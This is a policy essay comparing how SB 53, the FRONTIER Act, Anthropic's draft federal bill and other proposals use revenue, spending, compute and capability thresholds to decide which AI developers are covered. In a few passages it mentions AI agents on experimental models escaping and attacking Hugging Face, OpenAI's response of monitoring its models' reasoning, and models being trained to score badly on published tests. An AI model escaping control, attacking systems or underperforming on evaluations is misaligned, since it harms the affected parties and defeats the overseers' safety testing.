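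Exemptions can also give firms a reason to stay small. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop just above. They estimated that the laws cost the firms they covered the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost the French economy about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. Workers lost the most, large firms also lost, and small firms gained. This is the reverse of the ladder-pulling charge, in which large firms gain at the expense of small ones. The main difference is that the French laws exempt small firms.

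A $500 million revenue threshold should distort companies' growth much less than France's 50-employee threshold does. If a developer makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, a $2 million annual compliance bill wipes out the profit on $10 million of sales. Only a developer that expected its revenue to settle between $500 million and $510 million would gain by holding back. Frontier developers' revenue rarely settles, and Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about ninefold during 2025. France also has many firms with close to 50 employees, whereas there may be no frontier developer with revenue close to $500 million. The incentive to hold back would grow if the duties became more expensive, however. If compliance cost $20 million a year, the range would extend to $600 million.

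Developers are more likely to respond by adjusting when and how they count revenue. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company on track to reach $501 million by the end of December could put off a $2 million contract until January and stay in the lower tier for another year. It might also try to count only its own share of sales made through cloud platforms. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help, because affiliates' revenue counts too.

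### Who was satisfied

Appenzeller and Perault argued for a revenue threshold four months before SB 53 became law, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs many startups. They objected that compute thresholds go out of date as computers get faster, and that nobody can say what a model cost when several companies contributed to it. For example, DeepSeek made a small model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on the output of DeepSeek's own reasoning model. They estimate that the last training run probably cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind the model at both companies cost close to $1 billion. A revenue threshold avoids this problem, and companies with high revenue can afford lawyers.

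Appenzeller and Perault had a higher threshold than $500 million in mind, though. They rejected a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold because it would cover many startups, and thought the $100 billion threshold in a Texas proposal would probably separate startups from giants. That threshold would cover Google and Meta but exempt both OpenAI and Anthropic at their mid-2026 sales. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion that May, so it hardly seems to need the protection. Appenzeller and Perault want a high threshold because training is so expensive that even a company with large sales may have little money to spare. But they would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it, so no threshold was likely to satisfy them completely.

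In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested exempting developers below about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and invited startups to say what the thresholds should be. Anthropic later supported SB 53, which set the revenue threshold at $500 million. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of US state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching that much annual revenue. WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups might, since a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital. But money from investors doesn't count as revenue under the state laws.

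OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but had become more supportive of state laws by June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the company published a blueprint for federal regulation that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted SB 53 to cover small developers with risky models, which is almost the opposite of Sacks's complaint. This would have raised startups' costs, so the coalition's position was closer to ladder-pulling than the exemption it criticised. The coalition may only have been looking for weaknesses in a bill it disliked.

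SB 53's $500 million threshold did not satisfy Sacks, who made the charge in October 2025, two weeks after the bill became law. Pietsch reported that he also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". The word "frenzy" suggests that he was worried about the number of state laws as well as what each one required. An exempt startup still has to confirm that it is exempt. If it paid a lawyer $20,000 to check each state's law, checking 50 states would cost $1 million. A simple revenue test keeps this cost down because a company knows its own sales, but a complicated definition of training cost would not.

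### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes imposing duties only on developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The framework counts only AI revenue, whereas under the state laws an oil company's fuel sales could make it a large frontier developer.

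Anthropic then turned the framework into a bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document with an empty findings section, a choice of titles and blanks for some of the penalties. The text doesn't name Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed where it came from in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

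The draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator and require outside evaluators to assess models every 180 days. A federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. States could no longer make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting or evaluation of frontier models. The draft keeps the 10^25 threshold and a $500 million revenue test but, like California's law, has two tiers of developer. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^25 operations is a frontier developer, whatever their revenue.

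The table shows how several laws and proposals would treat a startup that has $30 million in revenue, spends $100 million a year on research and has trained a model using 2 × 10^25 operations. The information on the House draft comes from ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

| Law or proposal | Revenue or spending test | The startup's position |
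|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted | Over $500 million in revenue for the upper tier | No duties, because its model is below 10^26 |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Over $50 million in revenue for the lower tier and $500 million for the upper | No duties as a frontier developer |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | No duties |
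| Anthropic's draft bill, September 2026 | $500 million revenue test | A frontier developer, but below the revenue test |

### Would the draft sweep in most of Silicon Valley?

On October 17, Sacks attacked the draft in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, after Amodei had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's threshold, EconoTimes reports.

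He is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. A training run of that size now costs about $14 million. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the same rate, it will cost about $3.5 million in a little over four years, which many startups will be able to afford. But Anthropic's framework bases the threshold on the compute it might take to train a dangerous model, an amount Anthropic notes may fall. On that view, the leaders' growing use of compute is no reason to raise the threshold.

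Sacks has a better argument in how the draft treats fine-tuning than in the age of the threshold. The draft adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning or other material change. A startup that spends $5,000 adapting an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train has therefore arguably trained a frontier model, even though another company did nearly all the computing. Many startups adapt open-weight models, so on this reading the lower tier could grow to include much of Silicon Valley. The European Commission's one-third rule for modified models largely avoids the problem, and Anthropic could add a similar rule to its draft without weakening anything that matters for safety.

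The revenue test answers much of what remains of the objection. The startup in the table would need nearly 17 times its current sales to pass $500 million, and most startups never get near that figure. According to Rijo's summary, the duties to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay for outside evaluation apply to the biggest labs. If the lower tier requires about as much as California's basic tier does, the cost is closer to $100,000 a year than to $2 million, and "sweep in" is a misleading description. Sacks's objection would be strong if small developers had to hire evaluators every 180 days.

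A suspension would hurt developers just above the revenue threshold more than larger ones. A company with $600 million in annual sales and a single model would lose about $74 million in revenue during a 45-day suspension, while a larger company with several models could keep selling the others. But a court could order a suspension only if the model posed an imminent risk of mass harm, so few companies should face one.

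### Critics who found the draft too weak

Safety advocates criticised the same draft for requiring too little. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, and that it puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress.

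The power to block models drew the angriest response. *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the power applies only to a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court must consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users, but is not instructed to consider the harm from leaving it in use.

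These criticisms fit poorly with the idea that Anthropic wrote the bill to shut out startups. Cheap audits from undemanding evaluators would do little to raise a rival's costs. If the draft is self-serving, it mainly protects Anthropic from the government, by replacing several state laws with one federal law and making it hard to block a model. Exempt startups would gain less from either change because they have fewer duties to begin with.

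Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted to override state law only in return for a strong federal standard, and promised to revise that part of the draft. The new version would make it clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He also said that the power to block models needs safeguards against abuse, but that the requirements for using it can't be so strict that nobody does. Mowshowitz found the reply inadequate and still considered the draft too weak to justify overriding state law.

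### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to SB 53, according to Constantin. Its main request, published on August 21, 2026, was for the duty to monitor models during training and evaluation.

Kahn reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began monitoring its models' reasoning more closely during training and tightened restrictions on their internet access. OpenAI's request partly fits the ladder-pulling charge because the amendment would require rivals to adopt some measures that OpenAI had already chosen for itself. But a sincere company that had just learned how its own agents could escape would ask for the same thing.

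The effect on small developers depends on which tier gets the new duty. If the Legislature put it on large frontier developers only, startups would pay nothing. If every frontier developer had to monitor its training runs, a lab with little revenue would take on a fixed cost that could be far higher than the cost of the basic duties. Monitoring might still be worth requiring, because a small lab's agents can escape too, but the exemption would no longer do much to answer the charge.

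### Can startups rely on the exemption?

A startup's investors may care less about this year's duties than about those it will have in five years if it succeeds and grows into the upper tier. This is a weak objection to a transparency law, because by then a $2 million compliance cost will be at most 0.4% of the company's revenue. The objection gets stronger if legislators keep adding duties. Illinois has already added independent audits to a law much like California's, and Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting are no longer enough for the most powerful systems.

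Legislators can also shrink the exemption itself, so a startup planning a training run for 2028 can't count on any particular threshold. California's September 2025 amendments raised the revenue threshold but ended the complete exemption below it. The June 2026 House draft would have put its lower tier at $50 million. Weeks later its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose upper tiers depend on development spending instead (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

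Inflation lowers a fixed revenue threshold in real terms, even if nobody votes to change it. At 3% inflation a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $372 million in today's money. Anthropic's framework would adjust its revenue figure for inflation. Adding the same adjustment to the state laws would be an easy way to improve them without reducing safety.

### What a threshold can show about motives

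In August 2026, Amodei answered the charge in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and he cited exemptions based on revenue and on training spending. He is right about how the proposals work. But a self-interested company could propose the same exemptions, either because a bill might not pass without them or because it doesn't regard companies with less than $500 million in revenue as serious rivals.

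The spending test in Anthropic's framework would impose full duties on a new lab that spends more than $1 billion a year on research, even if the lab has never sold anything. Such well-funded newcomers may be the rivals Anthropic has most reason to fear. But they can also afford to comply and to train dangerous models, so someone who cared only about safety would want to cover them too.

Sacks is also concerned about how regulation affects open-weight models, and a revenue exemption helps only some of their developers. Alibaba and Meta are far too large to qualify. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks. Anthropic's framework includes, as a possible remedy in extreme cases, requiring a developer to restrict access to a model it has already released. Anthropic could do this easily because it sells closed models, but the developer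 of an open-weight model hardly could. This difference could favour Anthropic, though it is also one of the main reasons open-weight models worry people with no commercial interest in the matter.

Anthropic has been fairly open about another benefit it expects from SB 53. As the law took effect, Anthropic argued that developers would no longer be able to quietly abandon their safety commitments as competition intensified. A company that means to keep expensive commitments is better off if its rivals have to keep theirs. Anthropic would gain this advantage even if every startup were exempt, because the advantage is mainly over OpenAI and Google, which can both afford to comply.

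## Would a test of development spending or capability work better?

A test of development spending would reach the developers that a revenue test most clearly misses, namely labs with billions of dollars from investors and a powerful model but no product to sell. But the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, requires both high spending and some revenue, so it would miss many of the same labs. A capability test would track danger more closely than a test based on money, but nobody can apply it until a model has been built and tested. The most promising design uses compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide which developers face the heavier duties.

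### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to regulate leading developers as companies, would identify them mainly by their spending. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models would count, not work on a program that just processes insurance claims. They offer this wording as an illustration, and legislators could pick another sum or count only spending on compute.

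Counting planned spending avoids the delay in the state laws. If a lab raises $3 billion in January and budgets $1.5 billion for research that year, the spending test would cover it at once. California's law would leave it in the basic tier until the January after a year in which its sales passed $500 million.

One argument against compute thresholds is that training compute will get harder to define. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to discover a better training method, then uses that method to build a stronger model with less than 10^26 operations. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model also counts as a frontier model, and whether the answer changes if human researchers helped with the discovery. Some future models may also keep learning after release, so much of the compute used to serve customers might count as training. A spending test avoids both problems. It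 also reduces the need to decide when an updated model is "new", because a company could regularly report any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The companies do change more slowly, but the amounts they spend do not. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, almost ten times the proposed threshold for a full year.

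The threshold could still be too high for safety. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $139 million, as in the New York example, $1 billion would pay for seven of them. Salaries and experiments would use up much of the money, but a thrifty developer could probably still train several frontier models a year without reaching the threshold.

They discuss the objection that a company could split its research between several subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in corporate, labour and banking law, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. A company-wide total is also easier to calculate than New York's training cost in one respect, because nobody has to decide which model an experiment belonged to. They worry more that dangerous abilities could spread to developers who spend far less than the leaders, which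 a spending test cannot address.

In July 2025, Anthropic suggested a spending threshold of about $1 billion a year alongside its revenue threshold of about $100 million, but it didn't make clear whether passing one would be enough. California adopted a revenue test but no spending test. If SB 53 had applied its full duties to frontier developers that passed either its revenue test or a $1 billion spending test, those duties would have covered a frontier developer with no sales and a $1.2 billion research budget.

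### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, 2026. It would put basic duties on anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that pass both figures in a higher row of the table would also owe the duties in that row. The figures are totals for the past 36 months and include affiliates.

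| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it, register with the government and send it summaries of the risks from internal use |
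| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate |

The spending figure for the large tier averages about $333 million a year over three years, a third of what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. The revenue figure averages less than $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million.

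The basic tier would be stricter than California's. Any frontier developer that broke the reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, so a small lab that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million. That could deter a lab too poor to be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. Developers would also have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, while California requires these reports only after death or injury.

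According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. This power would cover a dangerous model from a lab with no sales. But a lab in the basic tier would not have to assess its model's risks, so the Secretary might not learn of the danger until the lab reported an incident.

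Developers would check their totals on the first day of every month. A fast-growing company would move up within weeks of passing the thresholds, rather than the following January. Once the law was fully in force, the company would have 90 days to publish its framework. Moving down could take up to three years, because old spending would stay in the total for 36 months.

### What counts as spending

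The bill counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. A company would count the cost of chips when it paid for them or became liable to pay, even if its accounts spread the cost over several years. It would still have to estimate how the cost was split between development and serving customers. If a company buys $1.5 billion worth of chips and attributes 60% of the cost to development, it adds $900 million to its total. If it attributes 70%, it adds $1.05 billion, which alone exceeds the large tier's spending threshold.

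This definition is broader than Ball and Ramakrishnan's because it includes work on any kind of AI. A carmaker's research on self-driving cars would count, but only if the carmaker had also trained or begun training a frontier model. Spending on safety evaluations counts too. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society. That seems the better rule, though safety work is probably too small a share of most labs' spending to change their tier.

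The bill also defines an affiliate in terms of control "through an intermediary". On a literal reading, this excludes a parent company that owns a lab directly, so the parent's revenue and spending would not count. This is probably a drafting error, since the usual legal formula covers both direct and indirect control, but Congress would need to fix it to stop a rich company from using it to keep a subsidiary in the basic tier.

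### Why the sponsors added a spending test

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as California does, and had no spending test. Developers with revenue of $50 million or less did not count as frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws have no such minimum. The research lab with no sales would have had no obligations under the June draft, so the FRONTIER Act is better for safety even though it leaves that lab in the basic tier.

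Most criticism of the June draft was about its limits on state law rather than its thresholds. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours of its release. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the limits on state law, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The sponsors narrowed those limits in the new bill and also changed the thresholds.

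In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that tying coverage to substantial research investments would focus the law on a handful of companies and spare startups. The June draft's $500 million revenue test would also have spared startups, so this doesn't explain why the sponsors switched to a spending test. A better reason is that sales are a poor sign of which companies are building powerful models. For example, training Grok 4 cost xAI an estimated $490 million, almost half the large tier's spending threshold, when xAI's own sales were probably too low for California's upper tier.

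The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action as of early September, according to LegiScan's bill tracker (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

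### Three developers under SB 53 and the bill

The table compares three invented developers, each of which has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. None has affiliates.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | $20 million | $30 million | $1.5 billion | Basic tier | Basic tier |
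| Growing startup | $300 million | $400 million | $2 billion | Basic tier | Large tier |
| Retail chain | $40 billion | $110 billion | $700 million | Large tier | Basic tier |

The bill handles the startup better than SB 53 does. The startup has a frontier model and has spent $2 billion developing AI, so it can afford to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. Compliance at $2 million a year would be 0.3% of its average yearly development spending.

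Leaving the retail chain in the basic tier is harder to justify. *The California Report* warned against covering large companies that are only experimenting with AI, and this company may be well behind the leading developers. But it has trained a frontier model, and $2 million is less than half an hour's sales. If ability to pay is the reason for having tiers, the retailer belongs in a higher one.

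The research lab escapes the heavier duties under both laws. It has spent an average of $500 million a year, so it can afford to comply, and a regulator can learn little from its low sales about what its model can do. King notices the same problem at the top of the bill's scale, where a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and so avoid the very large tier. The venture would also avoid the large tier, which requires more than $50 million in revenue. A lab that spent $12 billion and sold nothing would therefore have the same duties as one that spent $150 million.

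King would put a developer in the very large tier if it passes either the revenue figure or the spending figure. The same change to the large tier would also need a higher revenue figure. Otherwise, any frontier developer with more than $50 million in sales over three years would have to hire an auditor. Congress could instead set the large tier's threshold at either $1 billion in development spending over 36 months or $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which would put all three developers in the table in that tier.

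The gap would matter more because the bill also limits state law. According to Trahan's office, states could not impose new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets, but the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether their existing duties would survive. If they didn't, the retail chain would have only the basic federal duties instead of its full duties under California law. Either way, California could not fill the gap by adding a spending test to cover the research lab.

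### Thresholds that can only rise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could change the bill's compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, but only by raising them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision. The aim would be to cover only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account better algorithms, cheaper hardware and inflation.

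Those instructions conflict with the limit on the Under Secretary's power. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, then by the first two-year review a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only about 1.6 × 10^25. The Under Secretary would have to consider this trend but could not lower the threshold in response. King wants Congress to let the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction.

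One argument for letting thresholds only rise is that a startup could plan a training run without worrying that an official might suddenly bring it under the law. But the bill already delays any change for at least 180 days after the final regulation, and a similar delay, perhaps a longer one, would give startups fair warning of a lower threshold too.

### Defining danger by ability

Compute, revenue and spending are all indirect signs of what a model can do, so some critics want to measure capability directly. In an August 2026 piece for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado asked Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. Maldonado objects that two models with identical capabilities can now fall under different rules, partly because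 developers can compress a large model into a small one that behaves similarly.

Maldonado wants this definition to keep up with the frontier and identify the models that pose the greatest risks. These aims can conflict, and CAISI would have to choose between them. Suppose three models can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen in 2026, and fifty can do so in 2028. A definition based on the frontier might cover only the best few of the fifty, while one based on danger would cover them all unless society's defences had improved. The EU's definition, which Maldonado cites as a precedent, can miss dangerous models in the same way because it compares models with the most advanced ones.

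King proposes a smaller change, which is to keep the compute threshold and add capability tests. A model would count as a frontier model if it exceeded the compute threshold or passed any one of a set of benchmarks that the Commerce Department chose and updated. The law could then cover a distilled model that took little compute to train.

Timing is the main difficulty with any capability test. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to appear during training, when developers find it hardest to tell what a model can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models, so a test just before release would not have prevented the attack.

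A capability test could also discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities. If finding that a model can help make a weapon subjects its developer to audits, and to fines for noncompliance, the developer has a reason not to run the experiment or not to publish the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because much of what the public knows about these risks currently comes from developers. They accept that a law might reasonably cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, but they would draft such a rule cautiously.

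Legislators would also have to decide what it means for a model to be able to do something. Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 2% of attempts. If each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.98^*n*

The model's success rate is 2% with one attempt and about 64% with 50, so whether a law with a 50% pass mark covered it would depend on how many attempts the testers allowed. The rules would therefore need to set the number of attempts, the computing power available for each one and the tools the model could use. Developers would want to know these details in advance, but publishing the tasks would let a developer train its model to do badly on them.

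### Who would do the testing

Developers know their models best and can test them most cheaply, but they also gain the most from a result that leaves them outside the law's scope. Government testers have no such interest. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, which already develops tests for advanced models but has no legal power to regulate. CAISI could design the tests, and other officials could decide what follows from the results. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029.

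Private evaluators are the third possibility, and the FRONTIER Act relies on them for its top tier. Each evaluator would need a federal licence and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. If an evaluator approved models whose precautions turned out to be inadequate, the Under Secretary would revoke its licence, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored.

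King expects competition between evaluators to reward good work, because no developer will want to hire one that is slow or incompetent. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator might also avoid one known to be strict. The threat of losing a licence works against this, though perhaps only after something has gone wrong. If test results determined which law applied, developers would have even more reason to look for a lenient evaluator, so it would be safer for the government to assign one.

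Under the bill, licensed evaluators would study only developers that had already passed the highest revenue and spending thresholds. Their findings could lead to corrective action or an emergency order but would not affect a developer's tier.

### Using compute to choose whom to test

Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter could solve several of these problems if a law made developers' duties depend on test results. Besides the early precautions they recommend, the law could have independent testers examine any model above, say, 10^25 operations, during training and again before release or extensive internal use. If a model showed a dangerous ability, its developer would need a safety framework, audits and close monitoring, whatever its revenue or spending. Otherwise, the developer would have to do little more than report major changes that might call for another test.

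All three developers in the table would have to submit their models. The research lab, which sells almost nothing, would face the full duties if its model could help someone make a weapon. The retail chain would avoid most of them if its model turned out to be harmless, even with sales of $40 billion a year.

Compulsory testing would also give developers less reason to avoid looking for danger, since somebody else would look anyway. The regulator would still need the power to test smaller models, much as the European Commission can designate them.

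Testing more models need not cost startups much. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $500,000. A startup that spent $14 million on a training run of 10^25 operations would add 3.6% to that cost if it paid for the evaluation itself. In 2024, developers announced about two models a month above that threshold. Evaluating 24 models a year would cost $12 million, and evaluating five times as many would cost $60 million, still well below the annual sum in the June draft. If the government paid, the tests would add almost nothing to the fixed costs that prompt accusations of ladder-pulling. Only developers of models with dangerous abilities would then have to pay for a safety programme.

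The hardest part of a capability test would be agreeing on the scores that trigger legal duties. Anthropic suggests in its 2026 framework that a capability threshold may make sense over time, as dangerous models come to need less compute. Legislators could start sooner with hacking, because government testers already compare models on tasks where it is clear whether an attack has worked. In biology, public tests measure knowledge better than practical skill, so compute would have to remain the trigger for the heavier duties until someone develops better tests.
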